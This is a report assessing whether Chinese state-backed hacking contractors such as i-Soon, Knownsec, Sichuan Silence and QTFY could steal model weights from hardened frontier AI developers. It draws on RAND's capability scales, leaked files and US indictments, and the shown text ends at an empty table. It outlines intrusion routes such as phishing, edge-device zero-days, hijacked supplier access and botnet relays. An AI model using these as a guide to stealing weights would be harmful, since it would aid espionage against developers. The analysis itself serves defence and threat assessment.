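# Whether Chinese hacking contractors can threaten hardened frontier AI developers

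## Who are the contractors, and what would they have to defeat?

A hacking contractor is a private company or freelancer that a state body pays to break into computer systems, or to supply it with hacking tools, access or stolen data. Other countries besides China also have such markets. In the 2024 Defense One article *China is turning to private firms for offensive cyber operations*, Matt Brazil and P.W. Singer cite a Carnegie Endowment list of 193 publicly reported attacks by 40 private firms around the world, only six of them Chinese. The Chinese figure is probably far too low. The leaked files of a single contractor, i-Soon, name more than a hundred local firms, though outsiders don't know how many of them do any hacking.

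Chinese hacking contractors have three main government buyers. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) handles foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) runs the police, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the military. In the Justice Department's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* (2025), US prosecutors allege that the MSS and MPS use "an extensive network of private companies and contractors" to obscure their own part in break-ins. Much of the buying happens far from Beijing. The contractor i-Soon alone worked with at least 43 separate MSS and MPS bureaus in 31 provinces and municipalities, according to the FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025). Provincial offices may still be well equipped. *BIETA* (Thorne,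 2025), a study of a Beijing institute with almost certain ties to the MSS, concludes that the ministry very likely supplies technology for cyber operations that provincial state security departments run.

Brazil and Singer think Beijing most likely turned to contractors because its intelligence operations grew, and a company can hire people quickly, without waiting for the security clearances that government staff need. The FBI cites plausible deniability as another reason. Skilled hackers were also readily available. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, traces a group of early Chinese hackers, the "Red 40", into the security industry, where some founded national firms such as NSFOCUS and Knownsec and others led well-regarded vulnerability research laboratories at Tencent. So hacking for hire and the best of Chinese security research have some common roots, but that does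 not mean they share staff.

Contractors sell a range of products and services. Some firms sell a tool and leave the hacking to the customer. In August 2026 the US government took down QScan and QTRouter, two platforms run by a Nanjing company that mainly served the MSS and the PLA, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*. QScan let its users scan for machines and infect them automatically. Other firms do the hacking themselves. Hackers working for Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company, infected more than 200,000 consumer devices to form a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one controller), according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. Prosecutors say that i-Soon sometimes hacked to order, sometimes hacked first and looked for a buyer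 afterwards, and also trained police officers to hack without its help. Freelancers sell into the same market. The FBI says that at least once, the hacker Yin KeCheng gave stolen data to an associate, who worked with an i-Soon employee to sell it.

Brazil and Singer distinguish independent businesses, such as i-Soon and its rival Chengdu 404, from fronts for the Ministry of State Security, such as Hainan Xiandun. The distinction matters for judging skill, because a front's successes may reflect the ministry's abilities more than anything a customer could buy on the open market.

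### What there is to steal, and how thieves get in

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models that are among the most capable of the day. Its most concentrated asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that hold a trained model's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them. Training takes enormous amounts of computing, data and research; reported costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights skips all of that. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model, but running it costs far less than training it. The developer's monitoring and usage restrictions don't apply to the stolen copy, and the developer can't take it back.

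An attacker can get some of the value of a model's weights without stealing them. One way is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy part of its ability. A thief might also go after research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and that an idea can leak in a short conversation. Weights are far too large to leak that way. They ran to terabytes even in 2024, so stealing them remotely requires a very large exfiltration, or unauthorised copying of data out of a network. RAND counts their size as an advantage for the defender, since large transfers are easier to spot or block.

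There is little doubt about Chinese interest in AI companies. SOFX's *China-Linked Hackers Driving Over 58% of State-Sponsored Tech Attacks* (2026) reports, using figures from the security company CrowdStrike, that China-linked hackers carried out more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies in the year to March 2026, with AI assets as the primary objective. However, "AI assets" is a broad label, and most of what it covers may not be model weights.

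An outsider can get in with a stolen password or a bribed employee, but many intrusions start with a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of it or has fixed it. A known vulnerability has been publicly reported and usually has a patch, but it still works against systems whose owners have not installed the patch. Old flaws can stay useful for years. RAND notes that the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw that its vendor had patched more than two years earlier.

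Hackers often look for both known vulnerabilities and zero-days in edge devices, the machines at the border between a network and the internet, such as firewalls, routers and the VPN gateways through which staff connect from outside. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries tied three Chinese companies, all suppliers to the PLA and MSS, to a worldwide run of intrusions. Their joint advisory, the NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), lists known vulnerabilities in edge devices among the ways in and records no zero-days up to that date. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, concluded in *UK and allies expose China-based technology companies for enabling global cyber campaign* that timely patching could have stopped those attacks. An organisation that patches late is a soft target, meaning one whose defences do not go well beyond common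 commercial practice. A hardened target's defences do, so an intruder should expect to find the known vulnerabilities closed.

Large thefts tend to require a long dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a network before the owner discovers them. RAND says that most advanced persistent threats, the trade's term for skilled and patient intruders who often work for states, go undiscovered for years. It cites a 2017 study of how long zero-days survive, which is a related but different quantity, so the figure is best treated as rough.

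### RAND's two scales

To define how much defence is enough, RAND sorted attacks by the resources behind them into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attacks at the operational capacity with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both scales unchanged.

| Capacity | People | Time | Budget for the one operation | What they start with | Matching defence |
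|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place | SL1 likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the level also covers insiders | SL3 likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
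| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4 likely stops most standard operations by leading states |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations |

The figures are upper limits. RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum, with each category including everything below it. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that are the highest priorities of the most capable states.

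For contractors, the important step is from OC3 to OC4. Both levels have a budget of $100,000 per person, but an OC4 operation has more people, lasts longer and uses a wider mix of skills, including recruiting human sources and carrying out physical operations. It also has state resources, for which RAND's examples are legal cover and the interception of communications infrastructure. A private company with enough orders could hire a hundred hackers, but its customer would have to provide the legal cover and access to a national wiretapping system.

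The defensive scale is less certain at its higher levels. The wording for SL5 is noticeably weaker than for the rest, and in 2024 RAND judged that level "currently not possible" to achieve. The experts it consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some held that SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Which level frontier AI developers have actually reached is a separate question.

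### Why contractors are hard to place

RAND's examples place a Chinese hacking contractor in both OC3 and OC4. OC3 includes operations by "industrial espionage organizations", which fairly describes a company that steals information for money. OC4 includes operations by many of the world's leading state-sponsored groups, and the contractor may well be one of these groups or part of one.

RAND's scale classifies operations, so a firm has no fixed OC number. This resolves most of the puzzle. The category titles are only examples of who might fall where, and RAND states that the definition beneath each title overrides it. If a firm's staff scan the internet with an automated tool for any system they can get into, that is OC1 or OC2 work, however good they are. RAND places even experienced hackers in OC1 when their attacks are completely untargeted. If ten of the same people spend half a year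 on one victim, the operation is OC3. If the MSS then adds intercepted communications, a recruited employee and ninety more specialists, the operation is OC4, and the firm is a supplier to it.

A company's size is therefore a poor guide to what it can bring to a single job. i-Soon at times had over 100 employees, which matches the OC4 headcount, but it split them among orders from dozens of bureaus, so any single job may have had only a few. A low price, by contrast, can understate a contractor's capability, because the job may rely on tools and infrastructure that were expensive to develop. RAND warns that once an organisation owns these, the marginal cost of an attack is far below the cost of developing them.

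Public attribution adds to the uncertainty about who the contractors are. Names such as Salt Typhoon or Flax Typhoon are security companies' labels for clusters of observed activity, and the agencies behind the 2025 advisory caution that the labels may not match their own understanding one to one. The FBI lists eight such names for i-Soon's activity alone. Different groups also use the same tools. *US Disrupts Chinese State-Sponsored Hacking Tools* (Arghire, 2026) reports the seizure of two, MicroScan and FishHub, that Flax Typhoon and other Chinese groups had used against critical infrastructure. Finding a contractor's tool in a victim's network therefore shows that the contractor built something useful, but not who used it or how many people supported the operator.

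Contractors could matter to a frontier AI developer in two ways. The first is by adding volume. The FBI describes a market that encourages "indiscriminate" hacking, which produces a great many attempts at OC3 and below, most of them against poorly defended targets. RAND points out that many attempts at a given capacity make it likelier that at least one succeeds. For illustration, if each attempt had a 2% chance of success, fifty independent attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. But attempts on a hardened target are not independent. A defence that defeats one OC3 team will often defeat the next for the same reason, in which case fifty attempts are little more likely to succeed than one.

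On the other reading, contractors supply parts and labour for operations at OC4 or OC5. The ministry or the military chooses the target, provides what only a state has, and buys in an exploit, a relay network or a team of operators. A contractor that could never steal a frontier model's weights alone might still contribute a great deal to such a theft. Evidence for this reading would be contractors using zero-days, or breaking into companies defended about as well as an AI developer, with signs that a state customer had equipped them to do so.

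## How capable was i-Soon, and is it typical?

On 16 February 2024, someone posted i-Soon's internal files on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They included staff rosters, contracts, sales brochures and thousands of chat messages. Analysts could not tell who posted the files, but they are probably genuine. According to *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering*, by the French security company HarfangLab, i-Soon employees did not dispute the files' authenticity when the Associated Press asked, and internet addresses in the chats matched servers that researchers had already tied to hacking campaigns. HarfangLab found no sign that the documents had been doctored but could not rule it out.

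i-Soon was small, and only some of its staff were hackers. *Same Same, but Different* (Bernsen 2024) counted about 130 names in the rosters. HarfangLab put the staff at roughly 70, and US prosecutors say it exceeded 100 at times. Two of the three subsidiaries seem to have employed mostly sales and technical support staff. The hackers worked in Chengdu, in three "penetration" teams supported by one security research team. In March 2022 an engineer wrote in a chat that only four or five people in the department could carry out break-ins. The whole firm may have had more. If each of the three penetration teams had five, the total would be fifteen.

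i-Soon's chief executive, Wu Haibo, claimed revenue of 70 million yuan for 2021, which Bernsen converts to $9.7 million, and expected to double it the next year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, which a court made public in March 2025, instead gives "tens of million dollars" for about the same year. Both can't be right. A mix-up of currencies would explain the gap, but that is a guess. The lower figure looks safer, since it comes from the company's own side and a chief executive had little reason to understate it.

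i-Soon relied mostly on other people's technology. HarfangLab concluded that the company could not develop its own exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and had trouble finding malware. Its platform for automating break-ins, which may have been its flagship product, was probably a set of well-known open-source tools with an easier interface. A chat about a police order for Linux malware suggests that i-Soon had none of its own and bought it from a partner. Bernsen found that NoSugarTech, a Chengdu start-up that also competed with i-Soon, supplied it with a flaw in the messaging service QQ and charged for each use. Employees complained about their pay and the quality of what they sold, and the sales team thought the lack of updates to one training product reflected poorly on the company.

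i-Soon's prices were low by the standards of espionage. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* cites a leaked price list on which data from Vietnam's Ministry of Economy earned $55,000 and data from other ministries less. Prosecutors say that i-Soon charged the MSS and MPS between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and charged extra to analyze the contents. If its claimed revenue for 2021 were split evenly among the 43 MSS and MPS bureaus known to be its customers, each would have paid about $225,000. Not all of them will have bought something that year, but the figure gives an idea of how small the orders were.

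### What the firm broke into

The list of victims is surprising for a company like this. SentinelOne concluded that i-Soon appeared to have breached at least 14 governments, as well as NATO, universities and pro-democracy organisations in Hong Kong. HarfangLab's longer list includes ministries in India, Malaysia and Thailand and mobile phone operators in Kazakhstan and Mongolia. The evidence for some entries is weak, because it comes from sales documents or from chats that don't make clear whether i-Soon got in or only considered trying. The evidence for the telecom entries is stronger, because the leak contained excerpts of call records, which show who phoned whom and where the callers were.

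Outside researchers had also been watching some of this activity for years without knowing that one company was involved. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* ties the firm to three Chinese espionage groups, RedAlpha, RedHotel and Poison Carp. One server address in the chats matched a domain that Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, had listed in a report on phone attacks against Tibetans. The Record reports that the FBI also links i-Soon to RedHotel. These links show that i-Soon took part in campaigns that professionals considered worth tracking, but Chinese groups share tools and servers, so i-Soon may not have carried out everything attributed to those three groups.

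The indictment is more useful for judging skill, because it records failures. Its contents are allegations that no court has tested.

| Date | Target | Outcome, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | A New York newspaper critical of the Chinese Communist Party | i-Soon used a flaw in the website and stole emails from the chief editor and a vice president |
| October 2017 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | Phishing emails to more than 100 accounts failed |
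| May 2018 | US Department of Commerce and its International Trade Administration | Phishing emails from a former i-Soon employee to about 63 accounts failed |
| February to April 2020 | A state research university | i-Soon got into about 21 user accounts and took data from several systems |
| July 2022 | New York State Assembly | i-Soon got into at least one email account and took data |
| 2022 to 2023 | A large US religious organisation | i-Soon broke into a mail server and gained access to about 200 email addresses |

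Phishing means tricking someone into opening a malicious link or typing a password into a fake login page. Both phishing campaigns against federal agencies failed, while newspapers, a university and a church body were breached. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and the attacks also differed in year and attacker. Prosecutors attribute the 2018 failure partly to multi-factor authentication, which requires something more than a password to log in. RAND lists that measure under SL1, its lowest level. i-Soon advertised software that could get around multi-factor authentication on Gmail and, in some cases, Outlook, so this measure would not have stopped every attempt. The SL2 benchmark calls for hardware security keys, which send a fake login page nothing that an attacker can reuse.

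Some of the most impressive access wasn't i-Soon's own work. Prosecutors say that a "close associate" of the firm broke into the mailboxes of the Taiwanese, Indian and South Korean foreign ministries, and that i-Soon's chief operating officer, Chen Cheng, sold or tried to sell the access. They say Chen obtained the access himself only in the case of Indonesia's foreign ministry. For the other three ministries, i-Soon's contribution was knowing potential buyers at the MSS or the police.

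### Why crude methods were enough

HarfangLab calls i-Soon's own operations "crude" and says the company got in mainly by phishing. This is consistent with its victim list, because phishing works on people and can succeed against fully patched systems without a single exploit. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated social engineering, exposed passwords and misconfigured systems as feasible even for OC1 attackers, because they depend on mistakes by the defender. i-Soon was also patient, with written phishing rules that banned mass mailings and told employees to chat with a target before sending any link.

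i-Soon's business model also made its work easier. It often hacked first and sold later, so it could give up on a well-defended ministry and try another. Someone who wants the weights of a particular frontier model can't do that. There may be only a few organisations with anything comparable, and all of them are likely to be on their guard. The data i-Soon sold was also easier to steal than model weights. One employee's login is enough to copy that employee's inbox, whereas an intruder looking for model weights would usually have to get from that first account to a small number of restricted servers.

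Many of i-Soon's products sort and search stolen email, from which HarfangLab infers that the firm and its clients had more data than they could read. A provincial police bureau with more email than it can read has little reason to pay for better tools such as zero-days. The leak therefore reflects what these customers were willing to buy as well as what i-Soon could do, and a buyer with harder targets and more money might have got more out of the same market.

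### How i-Soon measures up to OC3 and OC4

RAND caps the budget of an OC4 operation at $10 million, slightly more than the revenue i-Soon claimed for 2021. To come close to that limit, the firm would have had to put all its staff and revenue into a single job for a year.

The comparison is not quite fair, first because it ignores differences in wages. RAND's ceiling works out at $100,000 per person. i-Soon's revenue, divided among 130 people, comes to about $75,000 each, and that had to cover rent, equipment, entertainment of officials and any profit as well as salaries. A Chinese hacker therefore cost i-Soon well under RAND's figure. If a skilled one costs an employer $40,000 a year, to pick an illustrative figure, a hundred would cost $4 million, or about two-fifths of i-Soon's revenue. RAND defines each category by comparison with a team of a given size, skill and budget, so an operation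 that matches the OC4 team's capability for less money still counts as OC4.

The second problem is that a contractor's accounts leave out whatever the state provides for free. For example, according to the indictment, a police officer in Chengdu gave i-Soon the username and password of the website's administrator in May 2017, during the attack on the New York newspaper. That login would not appear in the company's accounts, but it may have been worth more than anything that did. HarfangLab also found that i-Soon could send its experts to a customer's premises to take part in operations there. In such a case, the company's accounts might show a consulting fee while the state paid for everything else.

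Both corrections raise the estimate of what i-Soon could buy or could do with help, but not the estimate of its skilled staff, where it falls furthest short. An OC4 operation has 100 specialists, whereas i-Soon had perhaps five to fifteen capable intruders. A large share of its other employees were salespeople, support staff and developers of data platforms. i-Soon could probably have assembled one ten-person team of OC3 standard, or at a stretch two, by dropping most of its other work. Even then, the team would have had to buy its exploits elsewhere, as the firm usually did.

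i-Soon's ordinary jobs were smaller than that. It charged $10,000 to $75,000 for an inbox, which is at or above the OC2 ceiling of $10,000, but the price included profit, and the work was often a few people sending careful emails. Most of what i-Soon sold therefore falls near the boundary between OC2 and OC3. A frontier AI developer that had really reached SL3 should be able to stop nearly all of it.

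### After the leak

The leak did not immediately end the activity. Recorded Future expected i-Soon to carry on with minor adjustments, and soon afterward it found new domains and servers belonging to RedAlpha and RedHotel. A year later, in March 2025, US prosecutors charged two police officers and eight people who had worked for i-Soon, including Wu and Chen. All ten were still at large, according to the Justice Department. On the same day, the US State Department offered up to $10 million, about as much as the revenue Wu claimed for 2021, for information on i-Soon, its employees and the officers (Bruce, 2025, *Sanctions On China-Based Hacker And Data Broker*).

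It is unclear whether i-Soon was still in business in 2026. Such a firm can survive public exposure; HarfangLab points out that Chengdu 404 was still operating years after its own US indictment. The company's survival may not matter much, because its people and their contacts can outlast it. Chen had left i-Soon by late 2022, yet prosecutors say he was still offering the MSS access to South Korean diplomats' mailboxes. The employee who targeted the Commerce Department in 2018 had also left by then. Bernsen therefore recommends that governments track individuals instead of companies.

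### How far one leak generalises

The leaked files are biased in both directions. The brochures exaggerate i-Soon's abilities. i-Soon boasted of a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", but HarfangLab found software flaws conspicuously missing from its catalogue and only rare mentions of buying them. The chats probably understate its abilities, since people complain to colleagues more than they praise their company. SentinelOne also suspected that whoever chose the files wanted to embarrass i-Soon. If so, the leak may omit some of its better work.

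Firms whose files leak are also more likely than average to be badly run, and badly run firms are probably less capable. If an unhappy employee leaked i-Soon's files, then leaks will over-represent companies that treat their staff badly. HarfangLab's analyst leaned towards a foreign hacking group, while admitting that this was opinion without a factual basis. If the analyst is right, leaks will over-represent companies with poor security.

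i-Soon was also small. Recorded Future describes it as "a relatively small entity" in a large network of contractors, and its founders compared their hundred or so employees with the thousands at Huawei and Qi Anxin, a big security company that gave i-Soon work. Qi Anxin owns Pangu Team, a group well known worldwide for finding ways into mobile phones. By contrast, Bernsen judges that i-Soon couldn't have competed on its own at the Tianfu Cup, China's leading hacking contest. Far better skills existed in the same industry, then, and sometimes one contract away.

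American officials describe the wider workforce as enormous. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, claimed that hackers like i-Soon's outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to one (Kang and Soo, 2024, *Inside Chinese hacking company's culture of influence, alcohol and sex*). RAND infers from testimony by Wray that there are more than 175,000 Chinese hackers, which would make i-Soon's entire staff less than a thousandth of the total. That number deserves some caution because Wray was testifying to the congressional subcommittee that sets the FBI's budget. The leak did impress specialists with the scale of the industry. Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the NSA, said it showed private firms "actually running operations and stealing data" (The Washington Times, 2024).

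i-Soon looks fairly typical in what it sold. *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes hackers linked to Integrity Technology Group, the botnet company, who stole email in Southeast Asia and let third parties read it. The quality of i-Soon's work, however, may be well below the best. *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes QTFY, a group that offers hacking services to the Chinese government and others. QTFY's tools let intruders work in highly sensitive networks for more than eight years before anyone noticed, according to *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026). Nothing in i-Soon's files suggests that it could have built tools that stay hidden for that long.

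### The Knownsec leak

A second leak, of files from the Beijing security company Knownsec, gives a partial check. The files appeared briefly on GitHub in November 2025. Chinascope's *Major Leak Exposes Chinese Cyber Contractor’s Global Hacking Operations* reports that there were more than 12,000 of them and that Knownsec has over 900 staff, about seven times the number of names in i-Soon's rosters. Knownsec, whose investors include Tencent, also has a large legitimate business with banks and internet companies, so most of its staff may never work on an offensive project.

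Knownsec's offensive side still looks much better organised than i-Soon's. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* (2026) describes a laboratory that researches exploits, a centre that turns the results into products, a division that adapts them for the military and a group that tests them before delivery. i-Soon bought or borrowed from others at several of these stages. Knownsec's customers include police bureaus, defence research institutes and probably the MSS. Costello's company profile, *The KnownSec Files*, also connects a subsidiary called KnownFuture to the PLA's cyber units and procurement.

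Knownsec's most distinctive asset is its data on internet-connected systems and who owns them. Its search engine, ZoomEye, scans the entire IPv4 address space every seven to ten days and can recognise more than 40,000 kinds of software and equipment, including particular firewalls and VPN gateways. An internal target library matches the results to their owners. It covers 24,241 organisations and about 379 million internet addresses, sorted by sector and by 26 regions. For a customer with a new exploit for a particular firewall model, this would cut the search for vulnerable victims from weeks to perhaps minutes. Knownsec can therefore make a real contribution to someone else's operation even if it never breaks into anything itself. The data is less useful against an AI developer, whose name and main offices are already public and whose model weights should not be on a machine that an internet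 scan can reach.

The evidence about Knownsec is weaker than some descriptions of the company suggest. DomainTools compares Knownsec to a maker of cyber-weapons, but had only 65 of the leaked documents, many of them product descriptions. KELA's *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak* calls the leak "alleged" in its title. Risky Bulletin's *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked* cites the security blog NetAskari, which found that the supposed cyber weapons looked like ordinary remote-access and data-extraction tools of the sort that police forces use. An entry in the target library shows that Knownsec catalogued an organisation's machines, but doesn't show that it broke into them.

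Even on the sceptical reading, Knownsec had several times as many staff as i-Soon and employed its own exploit researchers. i-Soon's record is therefore better treated as a low estimate for the industry than as an average. It is hard to tell how low from brochures and organisation charts, because they describe what a company can offer but not whether it has ever got past a good defence.

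## What have more capable contractors done against edge devices and telecom networks?

Other Chinese contractors have gone further than i-Soon, sometimes by using zero-days. Most began at the edge of the victim's network.

### Why intruders start at the edge

A VPN gateway has to accept connections from anyone on the internet because it can't identify employees until they log in. An attacker can therefore reach its login page and try to exploit a flaw in it. The gateway also connects to the internal network and often handles the passwords of everyone who connects through it, so an intruder who controls it may be able to get further in by logging in as a real employee.

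Edge devices are also hard to monitor. Most large companies run software on their laptops and servers that reports odd behaviour to a security team, but the makers of firewalls and routers rarely let customers install such software on them. Patching a device can briefly cut off everyone who depends on it, so some owners delay patching. Because thousands of organisations buy the same model, an exploit that works on one device works on many others.

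However, an intruder who controls a firewall or other edge device still has most of the work left to do if the owner has isolated critical systems from such devices. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force, makes this isolation one of its main recommendations. Public reports usually explain how intruders got in but are much vaguer about how far they went, so it is hard to judge what contractors can do beyond edge devices.

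### Sichuan Silence and the Sophos firewalls

The best evidence that a contractor can find its own zero-day comes from US allegations against Sichuan Silence, a company in Chengdu, where i-Soon's hackers also worked. In April 2020, attackers used a previously unknown flaw in firewalls made by the British company Sophos to install malware on about 81,000 of them worldwide. More than 23,000 of these were in the United States, including 36 that protected critical infrastructure companies. In December 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Silence and one of its researchers, Guan Tianfeng, over the attack, and prosecutors in Indiana unsealed charges against Guan the same day. The Treasury said that Guan had discovered the flaw and that the company's main clients were Chinese intelligence services.

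The attack lasted only a few days. The malware collected usernames and passwords from the firewalls, but an attack on 81,000 machines at once is likely to be noticed. Sophos soon began sending out a fix, which made the flaw far less useful. The flaw might have stayed secret for months if the attackers had used it on one carefully chosen company. The case is therefore better evidence of Sichuan Silence's skill in research than of any ability to stay hidden.

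The attribution is fairly strong. Sophos investigated for years, partly by monitoring devices on which attackers tested their exploits, and in 2024 published an account tracing much of this research to Chengdu. When prosecutors charged Guan, he was believed to be in Sichuan, beyond the reach of an American court.

### Xu Zewei, Powerock and the Exchange servers

Xu Zewei's case shows in more detail how a contractor and the MSS divide the work. According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, Xu worked for Shanghai Powerock Network and took directions from officers of the Shanghai State Security Bureau, a branch of the MSS. Prosecutors say that in February 2020 he told an officer he had broken into the network of a research university in Texas, and that three days later the officer told him to target specific mailboxes belonging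 to virologists and immunologists working on COVID-19. They say Xu later confirmed that he had the mailboxes' contents.

According to the charges, Xu and his co-defendant Zhang Yu began exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, a widely used mail system, in late 2020. Many organisations exposed their mail servers to the internet in the same way as edge devices, though a mail server is not quite an edge device. The dates in the charges imply that the flaws were zero-days, since Xu allegedly told Zhang on about 30 January 2021 that he had compromised a second Texas university, and Microsoft did not release patches until March.

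Prosecutors do not allege that Powerock found the flaws. They say that in late February an officer told Xu to get a list of other successful intrusions from a second officer, so the bureau was apparently collecting results from more than one source. Xu seems to have been part of a workforce that the state ran and probably supplied.

Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, said that the HAFNIUM campaign compromised more than 12,700 American organisations, but that figure covers the whole campaign, not just Xu's alleged part in it. The Justice Department describes only two of Xu's alleged Exchange victims, the second university and an international law firm, though it says there were others. At the law firm, the intruders searched mailboxes for terms such as "Chinese sources" and "MSS".

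Xu's access to the university could have lasted about a month before Microsoft disclosed the campaign. Elsewhere, the intruders kept access for longer through web shells, small programs that let them return to a server even after its owner had patched the original flaw. Hundreds of these were still on American machines at the end of March.

Italian police arrested Xu in July 2025, and he was extradited on 25 April 2026, according to *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas). *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges* (Cluley, 2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty two days later and was held in Houston. Zhang is still wanted. In October 2026 the US government was offering up to $10 million for information about him, according to *US Seeks Chinese Hacker Zhang Yu Under $10M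 Reward Programme* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

Very few Chinese contractors charged in the United States appear in an American court, so a trial would be a rare chance to see this kind of evidence challenged. It might not settle much about the hacking itself, because Xu insists that the police detained the wrong man. A jury could accept all the technical evidence and still have to decide whether he was the hacker.

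### Yin Kecheng and the US Treasury

American officials say that Yin Kecheng, the hacker whose associate worked with an i-Soon employee to sell stolen data, took part in the 2024 breach of the US Treasury. The Treasury used software from BeyondTrust, an American company, that lets technicians control employees' computers remotely. The intruders stole a key to BeyondTrust's hosted service and used it to reach Treasury workstations and unclassified documents.

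BeyondTrust traced the theft of the key to a zero-day in another company's software. While investigating, it also found and fixed two previously unknown flaws in its own product. It counted 17 affected customers. Bloomberg reported that the intruders got into more than 400 Treasury computers. Prosecutors say the activity took place between about September and December 2024, so the intruders may have had access for up to three months.

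How the intruders got in matters more here than the number of computers. They used the access of a supplier that the Treasury trusted, so they did not need a flaw in the Treasury's own firewall. An AI developer could patch every edge device it owns and still be exposed if it let an outside company control its employees' machines.

It is unclear how much of this Yin did. When the Treasury sanctioned him in January 2025, it linked him to the MSS and said he was involved, but didn't describe his part. In a separate criminal case, prosecutors accuse him and Zhou Shuai, a data broker, of a for-profit hacking campaign whose victims included technology companies, think tanks and defence contractors, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. charges Chinese hackers and government officials in broad cybercrime campaign*. Prosecutors list Silk Typhoon among the names for Yin's group. SecurityWeek's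 *Alleged Chinese State Hacker Extradited to US* uses the same name for the group behind Xu's alleged attacks. Xu worked for Powerock and Yin apparently did not, so the name probably covers hackers from several employers, and one contractor's successes can't be credited to another just because they share it.

### Integrity Technology Group and its botnet

A contractor can also be useful without breaking into the final target. A direct connection from China to an American laboratory may look suspicious, so hackers can route it through a home router in the same city, which usually won't. Integrity Technology Group's botnet of more than 200,000 devices gave Chinese hackers this kind of cover.

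Most of the devices in the botnet were cheap routers, cameras and storage drives in homes and small offices. Lumen, an American telecom company whose researchers discovered the botnet, found that its operators used both known vulnerabilities and zero-days to build it. According to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026), the botnet ran for more than four years, from May 2020 until the US government disrupted it in September 2024. Those dates don't show how long the operators stayed inside any one victim. Disruption may not have lasting effects. After the US government took down a different Chinese botnet in 2023, a sister network more than doubled in size.

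Evidence besides the technical match supports the link to the company. Wray, then the FBI director, said in 2024 that Integrity's chairman had publicly admitted to collecting intelligence for Chinese security agencies. The company, which is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, has called the American accusations baseless.

Unpatched cameras are among the easiest devices to break into, so the botnet's size is poor evidence of hacking skill. The botnet was valuable to the hackers who routed their traffic through it. Even a team capable of breaking into a hardened company would want its traffic to look local, and using a botnet like this would save it from having to build the relays itself.

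### QTFY

QTFY works for Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, the company behind QScan and QTRouter, and has the most detailed public record of any contractor discussed here. QScan had more than 200 ready-made exploits and ran over two million scanning and attack tasks on one day in 2024. An FBI official told The Record that QTFY had exploited devices in more than 130 countries. QTRouter is a network of relays that government personnel in four parts of China apparently used themselves, according to the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force.

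The three agencies list 14 flaws that QTFY used or tried to use between 2019 and 2026. They call only three of them zero-days, all of which QTFY exploited in September 2024 in the software company Ivanti's Cloud Services Appliance, a product for managing computers over the internet. The known attacks worked against a version that Ivanti was about to stop supporting, so even these targets could have been running newer software.

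For two more of the 14 flaws, it's unclear whether QTFY struck before there was a patch. It used a flaw in Citrix's gateways in January 2020. Citrix had announced that flaw in December 2019 but didn't release the first patches until the second half of January. QTFY used a flaw in products from Check Point, a firewall maker, in May 2024, and Check Point fixed it in the last days of that month. The agencies don't give the exact days of the attacks, so QTFY may have struck before the patch in both cases. If it didn't, it struck very soon after.

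QTFY's speed is probably a bigger problem for most organisations than its zero-days. It used the Log4j flaw in December 2021 and a flaw in Atlassian's Confluence in October 2023, each in the month it became public. It also kept a database of nearly a decade of internet scans, so it could look up who was exposed to a new flaw instead of starting a search. An organisation that patches once a month could easily be attacked before it installs the fix.

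The table gives the agencies' main entries, which they describe as only a sample of the activity.

| Date | Target | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
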